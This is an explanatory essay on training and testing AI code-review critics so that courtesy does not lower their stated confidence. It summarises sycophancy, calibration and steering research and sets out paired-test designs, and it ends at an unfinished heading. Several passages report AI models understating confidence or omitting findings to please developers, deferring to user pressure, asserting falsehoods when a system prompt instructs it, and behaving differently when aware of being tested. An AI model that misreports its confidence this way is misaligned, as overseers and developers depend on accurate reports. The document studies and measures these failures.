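A company can avoid this by splitting the work in two. The auditor first records every finding with its evidence, probability and severity, with no instruction about tone. A second step turns the findings into comments for the developer, and may add courtesy but not delete findings or change the numbers. A simple program can compare the comments with the original list and reject them if a finding is missing or a probability or severity has changed, for example from 90% to 60%. The company can still hide minor findings, but it does so with a visible rule and keeps the full list.

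This protects only the findings the auditor records in the first step. If the code contains a comment such as "the team is very proud of this module", the auditor may judge it more leniently before the second step begins.

### Where separate fields can fail

A probability in its own field can still be wrong, but an overseer can check it against results and adjust for the error. If 35 of an auditor's last 50 findings rated 90% likely were real, the overseer can read the next 90% as about 70%, give or take 13 points because the sample is small. Vague wording is much harder to correct this way. Some models give numbers that are no better than chance at separating real findings from false ones. If that is true of the auditor, the report should leave the numbers out and rely on the evidence and the suggested check.

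A number may also look more scientific than it is. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit where Barnes promoted using numbers alongside probability words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts resisted at first because readers might think someone had calculated the figures, but the analysts got used to the practice. An audit report can reduce this risk by describing the number as the auditor's estimate and giving the auditor's track record.

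Readers may also skip the probability field and go by the tone of the prose, much as half the people in the intelligence study never opened the table. The best fix is to put the number in the same sentence as the claim, as in "There is a 90% chance that an attacker can log in with an empty token." The other lines should not include hedges that suggest a different probability. This won't work for everyone, since 18% of best estimates fell outside the official range even when that range was printed beside the word. But a program can sort findings by probability and severity, so the login bypass reaches the top of the queue even if the overseer only skims the numbers.

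Sorting will not help if the overseer mistakes severity for confidence. A finding marked "critical" can sound certain, especially if the report gives no probability. Anthropic's documentation for its code review product describes filtering out false positives before ranking the remaining findings by severity. The course's sample list gives each finding a severity but no confidence, so an overseer can't tell a finding that barely passed a filter from one that is almost certain.

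Confidence and severity are harder to confuse when they are reported in different units. The auditor can give confidence as a percentage and severity as a consequence, such as the number of accounts exposed or the hours needed to repair the damage. Starting the severity line with "if the finding is real" reminds the reader that the severity estimate assumes the bug exists and isn't evidence that it does. The auditor should avoid "high risk", which could mean a probable bug, a harmful one or both.

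## Training critics to keep tone apart from confidence

Giving the probability its own line in a report does little good if training has taught the critic to understate it. That can happen when a developer rewards the critic for accuracy and courtesy together. If raters find "90%" harsh and "70%" considerate, the critic can get a higher reward by writing 70% when its estimate is 90%.

### How a courtesy reward lowers the number

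Let *p* be the auditor's real confidence in a finding, *q* the probability it states, and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the error is real and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the auditor earns −(*q* − *y*)² for each finding, which is the Brier score with its sign reversed. By the auditor's own estimate, its average reward is

−*p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = −(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*).

Only (*q* − *p*)² depends on what the auditor states, so the auditor does best by stating *q* = *p*.

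Now add a courtesy reward of −λ*q*, which falls by λ for each unit of stated probability. The total changes with *q* at a rate of −2(*q* − *p*) − λ, which is zero when

*q* = *p* − λ/2.

If *p* is 0.9 and λ is 0.4, the auditor does best by stating 70%:

| Stated probability | Accuracy reward | Courtesy reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.09 | −0.36 | −0.45 |
| 70% | −0.13 | −0.28 | −0.41 |
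| 50% | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.45 |

A constant λ lowers every finding above 20% by the same 20 points, so an overseer who knew λ could add them back. But raters may mind confident criticism more when the error is embarrassing. Suppose λ is 0.8 for a login bypass and 0.2 for a misspelt label. An auditor that is 90% sure of the bypass and 70% sure of the label would then state 50% and 60%, wrongly ranking the label as the more certain finding.

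Giving accuracy more weight reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. If accuracy counts *w* times as much, the best report is *p* − λ/(2*w*). With *w* = 10, the auditor reports 88%.

The distortion disappears if raters score courtesy without seeing *q*. A rater who reads only the courtesy line gives the same score whether the stated probability is 90% or 70%, so stating 90% is again the best choice. This works only if the courtesy line doesn't reveal the number. If the auditor writes "sorry to bring bad news" only when it is nearly certain, raters who dislike that phrase will still penalise high confidence.

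The derivation also assumes that training finds the best response, that someone eventually learns whether the error was real, and that the auditor must report every finding. The last assumption matters a lot because an honest 90% earns −0.09 on average and an omitted finding earns zero, so an auditor that could choose would report nothing. Developers can prevent this by scoring an omitted finding as if the auditor had stated 0%. Leaving out the login bypass would then earn −0.90 on average.

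### Rewarding evidence over authority

Leaving the probability out of the courtesy score protects an honest report of the auditor's judgment, but a developer who insists can still change that judgment. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) address this in *Pressure, What Pressure?* by splitting the training reward into parts. They argue that a single score for answer quality does not distinguish giving in to pressure from ignoring the evidence, so training corrects neither.

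Their training data consists of 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion. Each group has one question and two sets of evidence that support opposite answers. For a question about universal basic income, one set describes a Finnish trial in which recipients kept working, and the other cites a study in which such programmes reduced work. The model first answers from each set with no pressure, then answers again while a user argues for basic income as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. The model should follow the evidence it was given, whoever is speaking.

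A small language model that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another calculates most of the reward:

| Part of the reward | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | The answer does not contradict the one given to the same evidence without pressure |
| Context fidelity | The answer follows from that unpressured answer |
| Position consistency | When the evidence opposes the user, the answer sides with the evidence |
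| Agreement penalty | The answer contains hedges or supports the user's opinion |
| Factual correctness (mathematics and physics) | The answer follows from the unpressured answer, which counts as true |

Context fidelity and factual correctness use the same formula, so in mathematics and physics the correctness term only gives that formula more weight. In practice, the reward has four distinct parts.

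The model is first trained to imitate the answers it gave without pressure. It then writes four answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Imitation alone made the model less likely to keep its position. On opinion questions at the highest pressure, Llama 3.1 8B kept its position 88.7% of the time before training, 74.1% after imitation and 95.2% after the full process. Training an auditor only to imitate good critiques written without pressure may therefore not teach it to withstand an argument.

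Across seven models, the average rate of keeping a position rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinions. The implication-judging model that supplied the reward also produced these figures, so part of the gain could come from learning to satisfy that judge. On an outside benchmark, which gives better evidence, five trained models accepted users' wrong answers about 16 or 17 percentage points less often than before training, but still accepted them in 53% to 64% of cases.

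Mohsin and colleagues also removed one part of the reward at a time. Without the agreement penalty, a score for hedging and agreeing rose from zero to 0.29, while the other scores barely changed. Without the pressure resistance part, answers changed about five times as much between low and high pressure. This is fairly good evidence that the parts affect different behaviours. The "context faithfulness" score is hard to interpret, however, because they treat a high score as good, but in their own validation test always giving in scored 0.75 and never giving in scored 0.001.

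The training helped less with pressure that did not involve authority. When users described how much effort they had put into an opinion, the trained model did no better than the original. According to the paper's conclusion, validation and indirect language fell by 11 to 18 points on ELEPHANT, but models accepted users' framing and endorsed their moral conduct as readily as before. A developer who is proud of the login code applies emotional pressure more often than they appeal to authority.

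The agreement penalty would also distort error reports. It detects hedging by its wording, so it penalises "possibly" whether the auditor is 55% or 90% sure. In the derivation, this amounts to making λ negative. A penalty of 0.4 per unit of expressed doubt would lead the auditor to state *p* + 0.2, so it would report 75% confidence when it was 55% sure. A developer could avoid this by penalising the gap between stated and real confidence in either direction.

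### Rewarding words that match the model's own confidence

Researchers have worked on that gap for several years. Mielke and colleagues (2022) used the term "linguistic calibration" for training chatbots to match their wording to how likely their answers were to be right. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) aimed instead for answers that sound as unsure as the model is. MetaFaith (2025) pursued this goal with prompts that make a model reflect on its own confidence. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (2025) trained models on answers with hedges inserted by template. Others have used the Brier score as a reward, as in the derivation above.

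*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for matching its stated confidence to its internal confidence and for accurately assessing how well it has done so. The model writes 32 answers to each training question and puts a probability after every sentence. The researchers estimate its internal confidence in a sentence from how consistently its other answers agree with that sentence. The main reward rises as the stated probabilities approach these estimates, and the model receives smaller rewards for correct answers, calibration against the facts, and format.

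The model then predicts what share of its probabilities fall within 10 points of its internal confidence. If an answer matches better than the group's average, training multiplies its advantage on the main reward by 1 + *Z*, where

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

Suppose the probabilities match for three of an answer's four sentences, so the actual share is 0.75. A model that predicts 0.75 doubles its advantage, and one that predicts 0.25 multiplies it by 1.75. The researchers give this boost only to above-average answers because otherwise a model could state bad probabilities and earn credit for correctly predicting that they were bad.

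They trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of trivia questions. They chose half of these because the model expected its wording to match its confidence especially well, and half because it expected an especially poor match. They then tested the models on ten sets of questions covering trivia, science, mathematics and other subjects. A score of 1 means that expressed and internal confidence match perfectly:

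| Method | Form of confidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | Words | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | Words | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Words | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Same rewards, no metacognitive feedback | Numbers | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Metacognitive feedback | Numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Metacognitive feedback, then rewriting | Words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

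Both trained models beat larger commercial models given the MetaFaith prompt, including GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70). The trained models' answers also became more accurate, whereas the MetaFaith prompt lowered accuracy by three or four points.

The evidence that this skill transfers to new subjects is weaker than it looks, because Liu and colleagues first taught the models the answer format with 200 examples from each of the ten test tasks, labelled with the model's internal confidence. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Llama's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when the researchers required a match to be within 5 points instead of 10, and to 0.76 when they changed the multiplier from 1 + *Z* to 2 + *Z*.

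A model can also faithfully report its confidence in a mistaken belief. Llama's internal confidence predicted correct answers less well with metacognitive feedback (Brier score 0.26) than with the same rewards alone (0.20). An auditor that reports the same nonexistent bug in all 32 runs would get a perfect faithfulness score for stating 100% confidence, so security teams would still have to check its probabilities against real results.

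This reward penalises the kind of gap that a politeness hedge creates. But a question such as "Who was the producer of Compliance?" gives a model no reason to be tactful, so the model could learn to express its doubts faithfully about trivia and still write "you may want to double-check" to a developer. To discourage that, the training would need to include prompts in which someone's feelings are at stake.

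### Fixing the confidence before editing the tone

The last row of the table comes from a two-stage design. Metacognitive feedback first trains the model to give good probabilities, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then puts them into words. It receives the answer, 20 hedges suited to each sentence's probability, and instructions about style and audience. The hedges come from surveys of how confident various phrases sound to people. The company can change the style for a new audience without repeating the expensive training.

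Rewriting hardly changed the average match, which went from 0.84 to 0.82 for Llama and stayed at 0.83 for Qwen. Results on individual question sets rose by up to five points or fell by up to six. Offering 5 hedges per probability instead of 20 lowered Llama's score to 0.77. Three graduate students compared 120 pairs of answer sets and nearly always found the rewritten ones more natural and helpful than those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. The students did not estimate how likely each claim was to be true.

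Even a perfectly chosen hedge would suit some readers better than others. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to hedge and found that, on one set of factual questions, its hedges were more informative than the numerical confidence estimates it gave when asked. However, they scored each hedge by its average meaning, which they call a weakness because people interpret the same phrase so differently. They suggest representing each hedge as a range of probabilities instead. For an error report, it is simpler to leave the numerical estimate in the text.

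The experiment is encouraging evidence that a model can adapt wording to an audience while preserving confidence, but it doesn't show what happens when the editor's main task is to spare someone's feelings. Gemini had to add the right amount of doubt to match a probability it was given, whereas an auditor's courtesy editor should add none. An instruction to be kind also wouldn't give the editor a target probability to match.

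Splitting the work into two stages can simply move the distortion to the editor. Suppose training rewards the editor for courtesy and penalises it by (*q*′ − *q*)², where *q* is the auditor's probability and *q*′ is the probability that readers take from the edited report. If readers find lower probabilities kinder and λ is again 0.4, the editor scores highest by turning 90% into 70%, as the auditor did.

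It is safer to copy the auditor's claim into the report unchanged and let the editor write only the text around it. But the editor could still add, "I may well be missing something about your setup," which would encourage the developer to doubt the 90% even though it is still in the report. So the company also needs a reader, human or model, to estimate the probability from the finished report without seeing the auditor's original claim.

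### Separate controls inside the model

Researchers can also try to adjust tone by changing a model's internal activity, a technique called steering. They record the activity on examples with and without a trait, such as warmth, and subtract the average without the trait from the average with it. The result is a direction that strengthens the trait when added to the model's activity as it writes and weakens the trait when subtracted. If doubt, warmth and agreement had independent directions, a developer could make an auditor kinder without making it less candid.

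Doubtful wording seems to correspond to a direction in a model's activations. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found such a direction in each of three small models and showed that moving along it made answers sound more or less certain. How unsure Llama 3.1 8B sounded was only loosely related to how much its repeated answers varied in meaning, with an average correlation of 0.34 over three sets of trivia questions. When the researchers adjusted each answer's wording to fit that variation, the correlation rose to 0.55 and confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3%. But correct answers also fell by about two points, and refusals, which would be missing findings in an audit, rose from 19.1% to 27.9%.

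Training a model to express uncertainty in words may not change its numerical confidence ratings. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3 4B short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and the only clue is that it isn't in the white one. Asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should say that it "might" be. It was wrongly certain in 14% of such cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Strengthening 20 internal features linked to uncertainty corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences but only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings. A developer who adjusted an auditor's wording this way could easily leave its confidence ratings misleading.

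Praise and agreement are easier to separate. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) studied three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and flattering the user. In Qwen3 30B, steering towards false agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 points and the rates of the other two behaviours by about one point. This suggests an auditor could praise a developer without accepting a false claim that the code is safe, and resist false claims without rejecting true ones.

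These tests used arithmetic and simple facts, and the models almost never agreed with false claims to begin with. The researchers therefore showed mainly that they could add sycophancy selectively, whereas a developer would want to remove it. The separation was also less clean on harder questions about common misconceptions. The praise was flattery such as "You are brilliant", unlike the tact of a good reviewer.

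Warmth is harder to keep. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steered a model against sycophancy and measured the effect on both traits:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Against sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Against sycophancy and towards warmth | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| The same, with the directions separated | 51.5% | 43.0% |

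Warmth and sycophancy have similar directions in the model's activity, so pushing against one also weakens the other. Ogasawara and colleagues addressed this by describing the activity in new coordinates that give each trait its own axis, which recovered almost half of the lost warmth. They think the rest may be intrinsically tied to sycophancy, but their main model, Llama 2 7B, dates from 2023, and newer models might separate the two traits better or worse.

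How well such traits separate depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, the directions for the two were closely aligned, and either one controlled both behaviours about equally well. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual direction changed it by 19. A developer would therefore have to repeat the measurements for each new auditor.

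### From quiz questions to error reports

Of these methods, only reward decomposition was tested on a task that resembles critique. Mohsin and colleagues measured how much more positive a model's feedback was when users claimed to have written the work. Training narrowed this gap in four of the five models, for instance from 0.114 to 0.047 in Mistral 7B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap went from 0.005 to −0.018, so the trained model was slightly harsher when users claimed authorship. Mohsin and colleagues count this as an improvement, although an ideal reviewer would have no gap in either direction. The test measured positivity, so it doesn't show whether the models still reported the same errors with the same confidence.

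The other experiments used questions with short or multiple-choice answers, apart from some longer mathematics problems and conversations. Metacognitive feedback may be the easiest method to adapt to code review, because it already attaches a probability to each sentence and its main reward needs no answer key. It would need a way to recognise when differently worded reports describe the same bug, and a check against real bugs to catch confident mistakes.

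Such a check is hard to build because nobody has a full list of the bugs in a real program. An auditor trained with the Brier score learns to report the probability that its graders will mark a finding as real, which may differ from the probability that the finding is real. If the graders' list contains only half of the real bugs, the auditor would score best by reporting 45% for a finding that has a 90% chance of being real, even if training doesn't reward courtesy.

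This error could be large. Most of the findings from the coding agents that Paina and colleagues studied were valid, but few matched bugs that maintainers later fixed. An auditor trained to predict those fixes would learn to report many real bugs as unlikely. Planting known bugs in the code helps only if graders score just those bugs or investigate the auditor's other reports before marking them false.

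## Testing whether courtesy changes stated confidence

Planted bugs work better for testing a critic than for training one, because a tester can ask about one known defect and ignore the rest of the report. In a paired test, the critic reviews each planted bug twice, with the same code and evidence but a different social setting. Any consistent difference between the two sets of reports therefore comes from the setting.

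### One bug, two requests

To test an auditor on the login bypass, a tester edits a working file so that the check accepts an empty token, then logs in with an empty token to confirm that the bypass works. The tester writes a neutral request, "Please review this file," and a second version that adds, "I'm nervous about showing this to anyone." In another pair, one version of the file names a developer who will read the review, and the other names nobody.

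The tester runs each request many times in fresh conversations and records the verdict, meaning whether the report identifies the bypass at all. The tester separately asks the AI, "How likely is it that an empty token logs someone in?" and records the answer as the elicited confidence. Independent readers who haven't seen the request then read the report and answer the same question.

If *R* is the readers' average answer and *E* is the average elicited confidence, the confidence shift is

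shift = (*R*_social − *R*_neutral) − (*E*_social − *E*_neutral).

Two invented cases show why the second bracket matters:

| | Neutral request | Nervous developer, case A | Nervous developer, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' inference (*R*) | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Elicited confidence (*E*) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Confidence shift | | −0.24 | +0.01 |

In case A, readers become much less sure of the bug while the auditor's own numeric confidence barely changes, so the wording is at fault. In case B, the auditor's confidence falls as much as the readers' does, so the auditor's judgment has changed.

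An auditor that writes "possibly" about everything, no matter who is reading, has a shift of zero, so the tester should publish all four averages as well as the shift.

Reports that omit a finding need to be counted separately. Suppose 10 of 100 reports to the nervous developer leave out the bypass, and their readers put its probability at 0.05, while readers of the other 90 still put it at 0.85. The average falls from 0.85 to 0.77, which looks like mild hedging even though none of the reports contains a hedge.

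Courtesy can also change the elicited number. If the auditor expects the nervous developer to see its answer, it may give 62% out of tact, and case A will look like case B. The tester can reduce this risk by telling the auditor that the number goes to a log the developer can't read, and by checking how often fresh runs report the bug.

### Why counting hedges fails

Using paid readers is slow and expensive, so some researchers count words instead. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), a study of how clinicians edit AI drafts of medical notes, merged two earlier lists into a lexicon of 536 terms. Three reviewers labelled 386 of the terms as making a statement less certain, 46 as making it more certain and 104 as neutral. They agreed well (kappa 0.72).

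Those labels show whether a phrase expresses certainty or uncertainty, but not how much. "Odds on", "likely" and "maybe" all count towards uncertainty, although "odds on" usually means better than even. If an auditor changed "This is likely a bypass" to "Maybe this is a bypass" for a nervous developer, the count would stay the same.

The count also does not account for what a word describes. The lexicon lists "always" as a certainty term, but in "This check always accepts empty tokens" the word describes how the code behaves, and the auditor may be anywhere from 50% to 99% sure of the claim. A bare count would also score "not definitely a bug" as confident because it contains "definitely".

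Researchers disagree about whether some words are hedges or signs of confidence. *You should probably read this* (Katerenchuk and Levitan, 2024), a paper on detecting hedges in Wikipedia, lists "clearly" among the expressions that can mark a hedge. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) treats "clearly" as a sign of confidence. Its score is the number of confidence words minus the number of uncertainty words, per 100 words of text.

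Courtesy can distort a score like that without changing the claim. A 20-word report with one "possibly" scores −5. If the auditor adds 80 words of praise containing no listed words, the score rises to −1, so the report looks less hedged. If the praise includes "clearly laid out", a simple count gives zero because "clearly" offsets "possibly".

Other softening uses no special vocabulary. *A Survey of Hierarchy Identification in Social Networks* (2018) gives "Whenever you have some time let's give it a try" as an example of a hedge and explains that hedges are hard to detect because they are regular words in a slightly different context. An auditor that hints at a problem by asking "What happens here when the token is empty?" may also score zero.

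Even a perfect lexicon could not separate the two invented cases, because "possibly" can come from either tact or doubt. Word counts are more useful after readers have found a shift and the tester wants to know which phrases caused it.

### How BASIL separates evidence from pressure

When a request includes a developer's opinion, an auditor might lower its stated confidence out of courtesy, or because the disagreement gives it good reason to. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues add a third condition to help separate these. A model estimates a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then after reading that a named stranger believes the outcome will happen, and then after the user says "I believe" it will. The stranger's opinion gives the model information but puts little social pressure on it.

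They measure changes in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because the same change in percentage points can be a large or small change in odds. A fall from 99% to 90% divides the odds by 11, while a fall from 60% to 51% reduces them by less than a third.

Suppose an auditor gives the login check a 10% chance of being safe. It says 18% after reading that "Sam believes the check is safe", and 40% after the user says "I believe the check is safe". The log odds rise from −2.20 to −1.52 to −0.41, so Sam's opinion adds 0.68 and the user's adds a further 1.11. BASIL counts only the 1.11 as sycophancy.

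The researchers tried this on three kinds of question: how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action in a short story was moral, and whether an action was acceptable in a particular country. These are the results when they asked each model directly for a percentage:

| Model | Shift for a stranger's opinion | Extra shift for the user's opinion | What the extra shift does to a 50% estimate |
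|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

All six extra shifts were statistically significant, but the last two were tiny. About four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's total movement came from being told that someone, no matter who, held the opinion. In a test without a stranger, all of that movement would have looked like sycophancy.

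The comparison assumes that the user and the stranger know the same amount. A developer who wrote the login check may know about a gateway that Sam has never heard of, so an auditor could rationally give the developer's view more weight. A fairer test for code review would attribute the opinion to the author in both versions. In one, the security team tells the auditor that the author believes the check is safe, and in the other, the author tells the auditor directly.

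BASIL also checks whether a model's estimates fit together. The model states how likely an outcome *X* is before the evidence, and how likely the evidence *E* would be if *X* were true or false. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate it should reach:

P(*X* | *E*) = P(*E* | *X*)P(*X*) / [P(*E* | *X*)P(*X*) + P(*E* | not *X*)(1 − P(*X*))].

Suppose an auditor thinks a bug is 50% likely, and that a certain crash is 80% likely with the bug and 20% likely without it. Seeing the crash should raise the auditor's estimate of the bug to 80%. If the auditor says only 65%, then moves to 75% because the user is convinced the bug exists, its estimate is closer to the correct value but has changed for a bad reason.

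In the study, pressure increased error where models had overreacted to the evidence and usually reduced it where they had underreacted. This is mostly arithmetic, since pushing an overestimate higher must make it worse. Across all cases, error rose significantly only in the two Llama models. Because pressure can also reduce error, a smaller error doesn't prove that a critic resisted pressure.

They also trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers, using the same target whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. The extra shift for the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model had largely learned to follow the user and the stranger alike. A tester who looked only at the extra shift would have missed this.

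BASIL also reports that asking a model to predict how many times out of ten it would give an answer produced much less consistent estimates than asking it for a percentage. BASIL doesn't examine the prose a model writes, so it can improve only the half of the paired test that elicits confidence.

### Clean files, severity and noise

For every file with a planted bug, the tester should include a twin in which the check works, and ask about the same bypass. Suppose the nervous request lowers readers' confidence in the real bug from 0.85 to 0.60. If it also lowers their confidence in false alarms from 0.40 to 0.15, the auditor has softened both kinds of report equally, and readers can still tell real bugs from false alarms. If confidence in false alarms stays at 0.40, the gap shrinks from 0.45 to 0.20, a loss of more than half. Twins also expose an auditor that reports the bypass to everyone,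 whether or not it exists.

The social cue must not carry information about the code. A beginner's file is more likely to contain bugs than an expert's, so an auditor told that the developer is a beginner may reasonably raise its estimated probability of a bug. To isolate the effect of anxiety, both requests can say that the developer has been programming for three months, while only one adds that the developer is nervous.

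The tester should also vary the severity of the errors, because politeness theory predicts more softening for more embarrassing ones. If the shift is zero for a misspelt label and −0.24 for the login bypass, the average of −0.12 describes neither. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, so the tester should report the shifts for individual pairs as well.

Some of that movement will be due to chance. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play Werewolf, a game in which players argue over who is secretly a werewolf and vote to eliminate a suspect. When the researchers replayed a day of the game without rewording anything, 14–16% of the other players' votes changed. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of 2,939 moral dilemmas, trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the original text did. A tester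 can measure this noise by running the neutral request more than once and comparing the answers.

Other seemingly harmless changes can alter verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the dilemmas in the third person, 27.3% of verdicts changed. Replacing "my code" with "the code" could therefore alter a review for reasons unrelated to anyone's feelings, so the grammar should stay the same in both requests. When they asked for an explanation before the verdict, 22.8% of verdicts changed, so the tester must also keep the report and the probability question in the same order.

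The auditor should write its report as it normally would, without a form to fill in, because a critic that passes a multiple-choice test of candour may be much vaguer in prose. On a sample balanced across types of verdict, the models in the dilemma study blamed only the narrator 38.2% of the time when they had to choose a label, but 9.2% of the time in free-form advice. Only part of that drop comes from the classifier used to label the advice, which returned "no verdict" about twice as often as human annotators did.

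### Human readers and model judges

Each reader should see only one version of a report, or they will guess what the test is about. If readers' estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, 50 readers per version give a 95% margin of error of about 8 points on the difference between the two versions' average estimates. That is enough to detect a 25-point drop, from 0.85 to 0.60, in one report, but not a 5-point drop. Researchers could tell a second group who asked for the review, to test whether overseers who know the setting correct for tact.

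The test needs readers of every language the critic writes in, since a phrase that sounds doubtful in English may sound ordinary in Japanese. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) notes that cultures also differ in how often and how intensely people expect praise. A kind sentence that one group finds routine may make another suspect bad news.

Model judges are cheaper than human annotators, but they can miss the politeness being tested. The judge in the Werewolf study agreed with human labels on 91% of the study's own polite and blunt rewrites. On the feedback Zhao and Hawkins collected, it recognised all 31 blunt comments but only 1 of 14 hints. The human annotators could recognise "It was interesting" as criticism because they knew what the speaker thought, but the judge could not. A judge with this weakness would be least accurate on reports to nervous developers, where hints are most likely.

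*Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that cues in the prompt also changed how models judged identical code, sometimes enough to change which system ranked higher. It recommends swapping the order of the candidates and reporting how sensitive the judge is. For the paired test, people should also read a sample of reports from each setting, because a judge that agrees with people on neutral reports may not agree with them on tactful ones.

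Li and colleagues also ran the reverse of the paired test, changing a message's tone while keeping its content and certainty fixed. For example, they changed "Vote to execute P2 today" to "let's stick together on this one and vote to execute P2 today" and kept the same reason. Over 2,890 replays, friendly wording had no reliable effect on votes, and the average change in other agents' trust was within 0.01 points of the control on a ten-point scale. However, an exploratory analysis found that uniformly friendly speakers lost 0.08 points of trust.

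The researchers left out two other kinds of politeness because using them changed the claim. Deferential wording works mainly by hedging, and two human checkers agreed that only one of 13 hints had kept its meaning. This fits the advice to put courtesy in its own sentence, though the experiment used a single model in a game where everyone has reason to be suspicious.

### What current benchmarks leave out

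The closest existing design is *SyPS* (2026), which presents each situation in eight versions. Some add a line in which the user sounds confident, uncertain, emotional or eager for approval, and one tells the model to judge independently. The benchmark scores each reply from 0 to 1 on how far it affirms the user. But the score could rise because the model softened its wording, changed its judgment or left something out, and the benchmark doesn't ask the model for a probability that would distinguish these causes.

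Sharma and colleagues' feedback test compares reviews with and without a claim of authorship, but it measures only how positive a review is. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* uses the same measure and treats lower positivity as better, so a critic could improve its score by becoming harsher about good work. The paper also applies ELEPHANT's measure of whether advice accepts the user's framing, but nearly every model version it tested scored between 93% and 100%, which leaves little room to detect a difference. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) raised the ELEPHANT scores of human replies by rewriting them to show that the writer had listened, so ELEPHANT also penalises some ordinary courtesy.

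Other benchmarks challenge a model's answer and record how it responds. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), SycEval varies the timing and strength of the objection at once, while SYCON-Bench counts how many rounds pass before a model concedes. Both can detect when a model abandons a finding, but not when it keeps the finding and words it too weakly. They also can't replace a feedback test, because Naveed and Fain found that a model's tendency to change factual answers under pressure didn't necessarily predict how kindly it reviewed users' work.

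*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has people or models rate how sycophantic a reply seems. Its excitement component is associated with favourable impressions of the AI, but its obsequiousness component is not. The ratings don't measure probability, but they could help a tester check that the nervous request changed the tone. If the reports were no kinder, a confidence shift of zero is little evidence that courtesy leaves confidence unchanged.

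Audits of AI peer review already compare named and anonymous authors. *Prestige over merit* (2025) audited nine models and found that some biases hardly appeared in the final ratings but showed up in the probabilities the models assigned to each possible rating. A paired test that recorded only verdicts could miss such a change. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) found that AI code reviewers respond to the author's apparent persona and prompting style, but it used short exercises and simulated users.

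AI companies report related measures in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic scores sycophancy separately from "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Sycophancy was markedly lower than in Sonnet 4.6, and wet-blanket replies were slightly more common. Scoring both is sensible because a developer can easily reduce flattery by making a model unpleasant. But the two scores could both miss an auditor that is 90% sure and writes "you may want to double-check", since that wording is neither flattering nor discouraging.

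Anthropic has also used a classifier to look for sycophancy in real conversations about personal guidance. Willison (2026) quotes its criteria, which include giving "praise proportional to the merit of ideas", and its results, which showed sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall and 38% of those about spirituality. To apply the praise criterion, the classifier has to assess the merit of each idea itself, whereas a tester who plants a bug in a file already knows the answer.

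Anthropic's September 2026 card reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed system prompts telling it to assert claims it knew to be false. This is relevant to companies that write tone instructions for an auditor, but the finding is about asserting false claims, not weakening true ones with politeness hedges.

A critic may also behave differently if it suspects a test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the later card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. In a paired test, the effect of suspicion would partly cancel out if both requests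 aroused it equally, but a sentence about being nervous may make one request look staged. Testers can make both requests more natural by adapting real messages from developers and by using bugs that a project's maintainers found and fixed after the model's training cutoff.

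## Whether an AI critic should soften its claims

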